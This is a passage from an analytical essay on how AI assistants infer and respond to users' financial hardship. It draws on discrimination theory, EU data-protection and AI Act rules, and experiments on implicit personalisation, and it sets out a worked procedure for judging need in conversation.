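Combining cues has limited benefit. If three cues each have these frequencies and are independent within each group, a user who shows all three has a 59% chance of being on a low income. But only 22% of low-income users show all three, so the exclusion error rises to 78%. Real cues also overlap. Someone who asks for the cheapest phone contract is likely to ask about discounts too, so the second question adds little information.

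Whether a 26% chance is enough depends on what the assistant does with it. Suppose that mentioning a discount scheme gives a low-income user a benefit of *b* and does anyone else a harm of *c*, through lost time or irritation. Mentioning it to people who show the cue does more good than harm if 90*b* is greater than 255*c*, so *c* must be less than about 35% of *b*. For people who don't show the cue, 60*b* must be greater than 595*c*, so *c* must be less than about 10% of *b*.

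A single sentence about discounts surely does less harm than that, so the assistant should include it for everyone and ignore the cue. If the harm from a wrong guess is more than 35% of the benefit, as it might be if the assistant refused to discuss savings, the assistant shouldn't act on the cue. The cue can improve the decision only when the harm falls between these limits, and even then it is often better to ask. A prioritarian would give *b* more weight, which strengthens the case for telling everyone.

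### When a reasonable guess wrongs someone

This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, but some are worse than others. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat-check slip and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was black, and the woman may well have been right that most black people at the club were staff. He told her to try one of the attendants, all of whom were in uniform.

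Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) explains such cases as a failure to treat people as individuals. On this account, treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of how they have shaped their own life, and not judging their choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose. Both conditions allow the use of statistics. An AI system breaches the first if it keeps steering a user towards benefits after they mention the company they run, and the second if it assumes that a poor applicant will waste a cash grant because others did.

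Eidelson's account applies better to predictions about behaviour than to estimates of hardship. People mostly don't choose to be poor, so wrongly guessing that someone is poor may not mean ignoring any choices they have made about how to live.

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) covers more of these cases. It argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it *demeans* some of them, which means that someone with power or status treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on what it means in a particular society, and neither accuracy nor good intentions excuse it. Assuming that someone with an aristocratic surname is rich is silly, but assuming that someone with a Roma surname lives on benefits is worse, even if both guesses are wrong equally often. However, it is hard to know what a hidden adjustment inside a language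 model means socially when nobody, including the model's developer, knows that it happens.

Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) can account for hidden adjustments better, because Moreau thinks that discrimination wrongs people in several ways, including by making some groups subordinate to others and by reducing people's *deliberative freedom*. This is the freedom to decide what to do without having to worry about other people's assumptions about traits such as skin colour. A user who suspects that their spelling affects the financial advice they get has to think about spelling before every question, which is a burden even if the assistant guesses their income correctly.

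The standard reply is that all prediction generalises, as Frederick Schauer argues at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Asking about instalments is evidence of hardship only because people who ask are often short of money. A caseworker who relies on twenty years' experience also generalises from earlier clients, but with fewer records. Credit scoring generalises openly. In its judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union described credit scoring as assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that they will behave similarly (CJEU, 2023).

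Schauer is right that generalising about people can't be wrong in itself, since nobody could make decisions without it. Eidelson, Hellman and Moreau don't claim otherwise. They object to ignoring better evidence, to demeaning people and to making certain traits a burden. Schauer also accepts that some accurate generalisations shouldn't be used, including some about race, partly because people tend to give them too much weight.

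The same numbers can therefore be acceptable for one cue and unacceptable for another. If the cue is asking for the cheapest option, the 255 mistakes fall on people who happened to ask for it that day. A dialect cue puts all the mistakes on speakers of that dialect, and every other service that uses the cue will misjudge the same people again. Language models can pick up cues like dialect without anyone designing them to, and a developer should try to prevent this even where the odds are better than 26%.

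### Profiling and sensitive data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation or health. This definition covers a needs score, whether or not it is accurate. It probably also covers an assistant that estimates a user's income to decide what to tell them. It is less clear whether it covers a model whose answers merely shift with the user's wording.

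Profiling is legal if the organisation tells people about it and has a lawful ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights don't override. The organisation must also use no more data than it needs. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that in January 2025 the Court ruled against making customers choose "Mr" or "Mrs" to buy a train ticket online, because a railway doesn't need a title to carry a passenger. Similarly, an assistant rarely needs to know a user's ethnicity to explain a savings account.

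Stricter rules apply to *special categories* of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. An organisation can use these only under a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Poverty isn't on the list, so a note in the charity's files that the man sleeps in his car is ordinary personal data, while a note about his chronic illness is special-category data.

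Inferences can fall under the stricter rules too. The CJEU case *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of interests by heads of publicly funded bodies, including the names of their spouses and partners. Such names aren't sensitive in themselves, but a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special-category data, because a narrower reading would undermine the protection.

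Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though customers may be buying medicine for someone else. So if an assistant concludes that the man has diabetes because he asked how to keep insulin cool, that conclusion is probably health data even if the insulin is his brother's.

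Taken literally, this reasoning could make almost everything sensitive, since a shopping list can suggest a religion or an illness. The Court has not said clearly where the limit is. The safest course for a developer is to avoid drawing or storing such conclusions unless the user's request depends on them.

### Scores that amount to decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special-category data.

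The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and an outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to give a detailed explanation would fall on the bank rather than SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't fulfill it because it didn't know how the score worked.

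A charity that buys a needs score from a software company and nearly always houses the top scorer would be in a similar position. Applicants' explicit consent would be a weak justification, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and someone sleeping in a car is hardly free to refuse. The charity would do better to have a caseworker who weighs the score against other facts and sometimes departs from it. Leaving applicants with close scores unranked also helps here, because the caseworker then has to decide between them.

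In February 2025 the Court also ruled on what an explanation must contain. According to Mondaq's summary of the case, which concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data the organisation used and how. Jordan's secret list of 57 indicators would be hard to defend under that rule.

Article 22 does not apply to most conversations, because an effect such as a slightly different budget plan is not significant. The rules on profiling and special-category data still apply to those conversations.

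In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data and Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the member states' first draft appeared to drop both changes. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this position leaves the definition formally unchanged but makes it easier to train AI on personal data. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, before negotiations begin, so the existing GDPR still applies. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 Act, mainly for decisions that don't use special-category data.

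### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. The first is exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that infers a user is desperate for cash and talks them into a ruinous loan would probably break the ban, but one that makes the same inference and mentions free debt advice would not. The ban therefore restricts how a system uses an estimate of hardship but doesn't stop it from making one.

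The second is a form of *social scoring*, in which a system evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The Act bans this if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A needs score that uses housing facts to allocate housing should be legal. If the charity marked applicants down for unpaid library fines or for being rude to its chatbot, it would risk breaking the ban.

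The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left these two bans unchanged and added others on AI-generated sexual images made without consent and of children. It also postponed the obligations for many *high-risk* systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these obligations now start in 2027 and 2028. High-risk systems include those that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Developers can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that a listed system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people.

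California law, by contrast, generally allows automated decisions but gives people ways to avoid or challenge them. Regulations adopted in 2025 gave businesses until January 2027 to notify people when technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those about housing. Businesses must also let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see them. The Act covers only for-profit businesses, so unlike the GDPR, it would not apply to a charity allocating a flat.

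### Checking for bias without knowing who is who

A rule against using sensitive data can make it harder to find out whether a system treats people fairly. In the calculation above, the system wrongly flags 255 of the 850 users who are not on low incomes, or 30%. If 170 of the 850 belong to an ethnic minority and the system wrongly flags 102 of them, their error rate is 60%, compared with 22.5% for the other 680. A developer who has no data on ethnicity can calculate only the overall rate of 30%.

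Guessing ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the problem, because under the Court's rulings the guesses are probably special-category data too, and guessing also adds errors. The developer could ask a sample of users for explicit consent, but people who have had bad experiences with institutions may be the least likely to volunteer. Comparisons by income avoid this difficulty because income isn't a special category.

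The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data for finding and correcting bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. One of their reasons was that biased eligibility tools can prevent groups from getting public services. The use must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six further conditions apply:

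1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse and protects the data with up-to-date measures, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, under documented controls.
4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
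6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

Europe's data-protection authorities had asked for limits like these. The National Law Review reports that, in a joint opinion in January 2026, they wanted any such use to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

Under these conditions, a developer who can find the bias by changing the names in made-up messages has to do that instead of collecting users' ethnicity. Made-up messages can't show how often real users suffer the error, though, so real data may still be necessary. The fourth condition appears to prevent the charity from giving its data to an independent auditor, who might have to design the tests and let the charity's staff run them. Because the data has to be deleted, checking again a year later could require collecting it again.

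The extension permits these checks but doesn't require them. A charity that never checks for a gap like the one between 60% and 22.5% doesn't break this provision, although the bias itself may still break discrimination law.

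## What language models assume about users' circumstances

*Implicit personalisation* means that a language model infers traits the user has not stated, such as guessing from their spelling that they are poor, and adjusts its answers accordingly.

Many of the experiments have used small or older models, partly because researchers can examine a model's internal workings only if its developer has released it. The results are therefore better evidence of how these judgements go wrong than of how often they go wrong in the newest assistants.

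### Reading a model's guess about the user

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which now have successors. Each simulated user began with an introduction, then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or jokes that friends or family made about them. Some introductions stated a group, as in "I'm a person with low income", while others were only a greeting. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypes of a group, such as laziness for people of low socio-economic status.

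To see what a model had inferred, the researchers used *linear probes*. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from that list. For each possible answer *k*, it has a list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>k</sub>*, and it picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k\,(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

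The possible answers for socio-economic status were "high", "low" and "no information". The researchers trained the probes on 442 introductions, each followed by the words "I think the socio-economic status of this user is". They then inserted the same words at later points in the conversations and checked the probes' outputs. As a second measure, they checked whether the model was more likely to continue with "high" or "low".

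The table shows the results after six rounds in which users never stated their status.

| | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads "high", neutral topics | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe reads "high", high-status stereotypes | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe reads "low", neutral topics | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Probe reads "low", low-status stereotypes | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| "Low" is the likelier word, neutral topics | 92% | 100% | 31% |
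| "Low" is the likelier word, low-status stereotypes | 96% | 100% | 77% |

Stereotypes clearly affected Gemma's probe, but it also read "low" in most conversations about things like bread and water. That may be a fault in the probe, because its readings became more random as neutral conversations went on. Llama always gave "low" the higher probability, whatever the user talked about. For OLMo, the two measures gave conflicting results. The evidence on race is much clearer. Gemma's probe read "Asian" in 7% of neutral conversations and 99% of those with stereotypically Asian topics, such as miso soup.

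The models almost never mentioned the inferred status in their answers. When the simulated user asked whether they could afford a house or which phone to buy, at most 0.9% of answers named the stereotyped group. But the researchers counted only explicit mentions, so their measure would not have detected a model that steered a user towards a cheap phone because of a stereotype. They did notice that Llama in particular suggested "high-end options" to users who had said they were rich and "budget-friendly" ones to users who had said they were poor.

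Asking the model about the user's status is no better as a check. When users had stated their status and then kept to neutral topics, the probe for Gemma could still identify that status in 99.8% of conversations after six rounds. Yet Gemma never answered correctly when the user asked, "What is my socio-economic status?"

### When a stereotype conflicts with what the user said

Some simulated users stated one status and then discussed topics associated with the other. Gemma's probe switched to the stereotyped status in 17% of conversations with users who had said they were rich, and in 10% with users who had said they were poor. The other two models' probes never switched. But when users had stated a low income and then discussed high-status topics, OLMo's probe returned "no information" about half the time, compared with 13% after neutral topics. OLMo still gave "low" the higher probability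 every time, so it had kept some information about the user's status.

Stereotypes about gender and race overrode users' statements more often. Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations. When users said they were Black and then discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics, Gemma's probe indicated "Hispanic" in 74% of conversations.

The researchers corrected these errors by *steering*, which means changing the model's internal numbers while it produces an answer. They took the probe's weights for the group the user had stated, multiplied them by a factor *N* and added them at ten of the later layers:

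$$h' = h + N\,w_k$$

They found a suitable *N* for each model by trial and error. If *N* is too small, little changes, and if it is far too large, the text becomes incoherent. One of Gemma's stories about a male user ended up repeating that he needed "to get a son".

With a suitable *N*, the stated status became the more likely word in every conversation with all three models. OLMo also got better at answering the direct question. When a user had stated a low income and then discussed high-status topics, it answered correctly 28% of the time, up from 3%.

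This steering works only if the user has said something to steer towards. When users had stated nothing, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered towards "no information", which mostly failed. Answers to indirect questions often mentioned the stereotyped group more than before. OLMo gave "low" the higher probability less often after low-status topics (44% instead of 77%), but it also gave "high" the higher probability more often after high-status ones (98% instead of 85%). The steering seems to have pushed OLMo towards "high" rather than towards neither.

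In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried a method that doesn't depend on what the user has said. They compared a model's internal numbers in matched conversations with and without a demographic cue, then removed the difference while the model recommended films. On three small open models, this worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. The study covered race, gender and age but not income, and the method's ability to remove one trait without disturbing others varied by model and trait. Even with these limits, developers shouldn't assume that instructing a model not to guess will stop it from guessing.

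### Real conversations and newer models

Newer small models also contain this kind of information. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that probes could read users' attributes from implicit cues about as well in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B as in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes scored about 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But simulated users who mention a stereotype in every message are not much like real ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 real conversations from users who had described themselves in a survey. The researchers added questions about topics such as salaries and benefits to the end of each conversation, then compared the answers that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B gave to different groups. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the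 most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. The advice could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The researchers also asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the users' traits. For five of the seven traits, it did no better than always guessing the most common group. On education, it scored 33%, while always guessing the most common level would have scored 60%.

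The topic of the earlier conversation, such as job hunting or travel, best predicted the advice. Someone who has just asked about an eviction letter might therefore get different salary advice from someone who has asked about flights, even if the model has inferred nothing about either person. Neither dataset recorded income, so the study can't rule out larger gaps between rich and poor users. The study is still a better guide than the simulations to how often such gaps arise, and it suggests that a model can rarely infer much about who someone is from one ordinary conversation.

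Assistants that remember earlier conversations have more information from which to infer a user's circumstances. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a user's opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun rights. In new chats about other subjects, its answers reflected the politics those opinions implied. The study was about politics, not poverty, but a remark about an unpaid bill could presumably affect later answers in the same way.

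Models still rely on stereotypes when they have a longer history with a user. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested how well leading models inferred users' preferences from past conversations. They were right 49% of the time when a preference fitted a stereotype and 33% when it went against one. A model is therefore more likely to misjudge a poor user whose preferences don't fit the stereotype.

### Simpler explanations for poorer students

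A model that is told someone's income can also draw unjustified conclusions from it. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models profiles of imaginary Indian and American students and asked for help with mathematics and science problems. The profiles included income, type of college and disability, but nothing about how well the student was doing. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS 20B.

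In one task, the model chose among five solved problems ranging from easy to hard. In the other, it wrote an explanation, and the researchers estimated the explanation's U.S. grade level by averaging the scores from three readability formulas.

Income was the most pervasive source of difference. In both countries and with every model, richer students got more complex material. The researchers measured the gaps as *effect sizes*, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation:

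$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}}{s}$$

The significant effects of income ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 puts the average high-income student above 58% of low-income students, and 0.81 puts that student above 79%. The largest effect was in the problems Qwen chose for Indian students when the prompt gave it the role of the student instead of the teacher.

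Income alone made a modest difference to the grade level of explanations. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade 11.1 for rich Indian students and 10.7 for poor ones. The gap grew when disadvantages were combined, reaching 2.55 grades between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles. Even at the Indian Institutes of Technology, elite colleges that admit students through this exam, poorer students from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged peers did.

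Simpler explanations may not be worse, and Gupta and colleagues take no position on which reading level is best for learning. Readability formulas mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so a higher grade level can mean worse writing. Plain language also helps people who went to bad schools or are reading in a second language, and poor students may be more likely to be in either group.

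One pair of explanations shows why grade level is a poor measure of quality. Qwen explained the same circuit problem to a rich student at an elite institute and to a poor, disabled student at a state college. The first explanation had a grade level of 18.7 and the second 8.4, but both make the same mistake. They find the voltage across a capacitor by subtracting 100 volts from 200, which doesn't work in an alternating-current circuit. The correct voltage is about 173 volts.

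The assumption does affect the answer, though. Both answers had the same length limit, and the one for the poor student used much of its space on basic definitions. A student who already knew them would have learned less from it, and nothing in the profile suggested that this student didn't know them.

Shorter sentences do a capable student almost no harm, but easier problems and missing steps withhold part of what the student came for. The models' choice of easier problems is therefore more worrying than the reading level of their prose. Similarly, if the man living in his car asks about a tenancy agreement, an assistant can reasonably explain it in plain words, but it shouldn't leave out the clause on deposits because it has concluded that he won't understand it.

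Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational systems offer several levels of difficulty and let students choose. That seems right, since students can judge better than a model whether an explanation was too easy.

Models also may not be able to adapt well to poorer people. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' writing with Reddit and YouTube posts by people of different social status. The models adapted their style only slightly, often produced caricatures, and imitated higher-status writers better than lower-status ones.

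### Choosing between a richer and a poorer country

Language models may favour people they assume are poor when they allocate something scarce. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank and differed only in country. One came from one of 32 countries in the Global North and the other from one of 80 in the Global South, based on a published list that also places rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore in the South. Each pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

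The table shows how often each model chose the person from the South. The first two columns give medians across the combinations of resource and academic rank, and the third gives the mean over both orders.

| Model | North listed first | South listed first | Both orders | Estimate at equal national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 48% |
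| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 81.0% | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 51.9% | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 2.3% | 20.4% | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models favoured the South and the two small ones favoured the North. The large models have successors too, and the researchers used newer models from the same three companies to proofread the paper.

To find out whether the large models were responding to poverty or to the region, AlDahoul and colleagues fitted this equation to each model's choices:

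$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{GDP}_S}{\text{GDP}_N} + c\cdot\text{Order}$$

*P* is the chance of choosing the person from the South, and the two GDP figures are national income per person. If the countries are equally rich, the middle term is zero, so *a* gives the model's preference between the regions at equal incomes, shown in the last column of the table. Claude had no clear preference, Gemini still leaned slightly towards the South, and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. The large models had mostly been choosing the poorer country. In a related analysis, making the southern country ten times richer cut the odds of choosing it to about a tenth, so a 90% chance would fall to about 50%. The small models favoured the North even at equal incomes.

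The order of the two names also had a large effect. Listing the person from the South first multiplied the odds of choosing them by 4.5 on average. Llama picked the first person in 95% of prompts that listed the person from the North first and 55% of those that listed the person from the South first. If a charity used such a model to choose between two applicants, the order of their files would influence the choice.

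Claude declined to choose in 3.3% of its responses, typically answering "Neither" and explaining that a choice based only on nationality would be discriminatory. In a pilot study that presented requests one at a time, all five models approved every request. The preferences appeared only when helping one person meant refusing another, so a developer who tests an assistant with one user at a time could miss them.

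AlDahoul and colleagues point out that favouring the poorer country can be a defensible way to break a tie. Their prompts gave the models almost no other information, and researchers in poor countries tend to have less access to journals. But using a country as a sign of personal need repeats the error of judging a resident by their neighbourhood. A doctoral student in Ethiopia may work at a well-funded international institute, while one in Greece may attend a university that has just cancelled its journal subscriptions. The professor could ask whether each student can get the article elsewhere.

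Gemma often seems to have mistaken the country of Georgia for the American state. When it chose someone from Georgia, it justified the choice by their closeness to the university in 40% of cases.

### More need and less ability

In one of the last two studies, GPT-4o favoured requesters from poor countries when allocating something scarce, and in the other it gave poor students simpler explanations. The results aren't directly comparable, because one study names a country and the other states a personal income. Still, together they suggest that a model can treat signs of poverty as evidence both that someone needs more and that they are less capable. Anderson's complaint about contemptuous pity would apply to a caseworker who treated people that way.

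Those affected would have trouble noticing either kind of treatment. A student doesn't see the harder explanation that a richer classmate would have got. A researcher whose request fails learns at most that someone else got the article, and has no chance to correct the model's wrong assumption about their library. Someone who benefits from a wrong guess has little reason to correct it.

Telling a model to put the worst off first would not solve this. In the gatekeeping experiment, that instruction would probably have sent even more articles to Ethiopia while giving the model no information about the person asking.

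## Judging need during a conversation

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. This is a reason for an assistant to consider people's circumstances rather than give everyone the same answer, even though language models easily misjudge those circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imagined 17-year-old who has only recently regained weight after anorexia and asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model's answer recommended eating less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice, but these habits could cause her to relapse. The answer told anyone with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only in its last line.

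### The same advice for different people

To measure how much circumstances matter, the researchers used a language model to write questions about health and money based on Reddit posts, and picked 48 that anyone could ask. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all have successors now, answered the questions without knowing anything about the clients. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for an unspecified user and then for particular clients.

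The table gives the ratings, averaged over the three models.

| | Unspecified user | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Health advice | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". A developer who tests an assistant without specifying a user would therefore see a reassuring score that applies only to people with few problems.

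Real users often say something about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question and collected new answers. With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores for an unspecified user. The scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same.

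These scores depend on the judge's accuracy, which nobody checked against human experts. The judge's instructions also build in part of the result by letting it subtract a point for clients with many constraints and add a point for clients with strong resources. We don't know how often it did so, but this rule alone could explain the gap of about one point that remained after five facts, and about half of the original gap.

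The judge may also have been too harsh in some cases. One answer advised a delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt to put a small inheritance in a savings account while he decided what to do with it. Kempermann and colleagues call this damaging, because the card probably charges over 20% interest and the account pays about 4%. A score of 2 or 3 seems low, since that difference costs about $47 a month on $3,500 and the next step in the same answer includes paying off expensive debt.

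The anorexia example is convincing without any judge, though, and it shows that an assistant can't always ignore a user's circumstances. Even without knowing anything about the user, the assistant could have opened the diet answer with its warning about eating disorders and put the card debt first in the answer about the inheritance.

### A procedure for one conversation

A developer could build an assistant to follow six steps:

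1. Check whether the answer depends on need at all.
2. If it does, look for an answer that serves everyone.
3. Use what the person has said.
4. If something important is missing, ask one optional question about the situation and say why.
5. Describe circumstances, not a type of person.
6. Show the judgement, let the person correct it, and don't keep it.

The assistant should first check whether its answer would change if the person had no money. For most questions it wouldn't, and the assistant should then not try to judge the person's need. Someone who asks what "arrears" means, for example, needs the same definition whatever their income. An assistant that skips this check will tend to infer hardship too often.

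An assistant can avoid both guessing at a user's need and asking about it by giving an answer that serves everyone. If it lists the free option first, people who need that option can find it without revealing anything, and people with money can skip it. This approach fails when the important part is hard to find, as in the diet answer, or when the assistant adds so many warnings that people don't read them.

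The third step spares someone who has mentioned having £20 until Friday from having to repeat it, but people also type and paste things that aren't about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who pasted in a job description, and a model took a detail from it to be true of the participant. Other mistakes came from class assignments and from a second person using the same account. If the name on an eviction letter isn't the user's, the assistant should find out whose letter it is before drawing any conclusions about money.

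Giving the reason for a question helps the person decide whether to answer. One question is usually enough, since several in a row begin to feel like an application form. A developer can choose that question using the rankings that Kempermann and colleagues collected. On debt, professionals agreed strongly about which facts matter most, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Their top five were income, debts, savings, family situation and health. Users' top five left out family situation and health, so an assistant is more likely to need to ask about those. On drinking and other risky habits, the professionals' agreement was only 0.15, so no single question stands out. The usual mistake is to ask before giving any help, or to ask for something that won't change the answer.

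The fifth step draws on the philosopher Florencia Luna, who argued in 2009 that vulnerability comes in *layers* and is not a label attached to certain groups. A layer is a part of someone's situation that exposes them to harm, and it can appear or disappear. The couple who may lose their home have overdue rent and insecure jobs, which are two separate layers. If they also find legal letters hard to follow, they have a third. Each layer calls for different help, such as a payment plan, a check on benefits or a plain summary. The label "low-income users" doesn't identify any of these needs, and it could lead a model to simplify its explanations for people who don't need that. The assistant would make a similar mistake if it found one layer and assumed the others.

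The last step is necessary because the judgement may be wrong and circumstances change. The assistant can show its judgement by naming the fact it relied on and what it did as a result, without announcing that the user appears to be in financial hardship. For example, it can say that it kept the payments small because the user's hours had been cut. The most common failure is keeping the conclusion after the conversation ends. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT treats something mentioned once as "a large core memory".

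Keeping personal information also seems to bring fewer benefits than one might expect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of each person's answers to a long survey for another, and no personal information for the third. The groups didn't differ in how useful, competent or appropriate they found the model. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow its advice than those in the third group. The first group's model had no earlier conversations to use at that point, so the cause may have been its instructions to personalise, which the unpersonalised model didn't have. Over the five days, the amount that people revealed grew slightly faster in the group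 whose model had summaries of earlier conversations.

Debt is different from relationships because remembering a court date is plainly useful. If the user asks an assistant to remember the date, it can do so without also storing the conclusion that the user is poor.

### A letter from a landlord

Suppose one of the couple pastes in a letter and asks what it means. The letter says that they owe £2,100 in rent and that the landlord will go to court unless they pay by the 14th.

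The answer depends on whether the couple can simply pay by the 14th or may need legal help. The assistant doesn't know, so its first reply covers both cases. It explains that this is a warning and that they probably don't have to leave on the 14th, because in most places a landlord needs a court order to evict someone. It tells them to call a free housing adviser this week, and mentions that a solicitor can do the same work for a fee. It adds that paying in full, or agreeing on instalments in writing, may stop the case. Then it asks, "Could you pay any of the £2,100 before the 14th? If so, I can draft an offer to your landlord. You don't have to tell me, and the advice above applies either way."

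"Are you on a low income?" would be a worse question because the answer would classify the user without telling the assistant what to draft. A user can have savings despite a low income, or a good salary but no cash this month.

The user replies that they could pay only £300 because their partner's hours have been cut. The assistant drafts a letter offering £300 now and the rest in instalments, which it says it kept small because of the cut in hours. It also says that the user may be able to claim help with the rent.

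Then the user writes that a brother will lend them the other £1,800. The assistant drops the instalment plan and drafts a short letter to go with the full payment, asking the landlord to confirm in writing that the matter is closed. When one of the couple asks for restaurant suggestions a month later, the assistant doesn't limit itself to cheap ones.

### Comparing four first replies

The assistant could instead have ignored the question of need, assumed that the couple were poor, or asked about money before saying anything else. To compare these replies, suppose that a share *p* of the people who paste in such letters need free help, and count the costs in invented units:

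- A person in need who doesn't hear about free help loses 100.
- A person who could easily pay, but gets an answer designed for someone who can't, loses 40.
- Asking first costs everyone 4 in time and annoyance, and one in five people in need don't answer, so they lose 100.
- Offering both routes costs everyone 3 in extra reading, and one in twenty people in need overlook the free help, so they lose 100.

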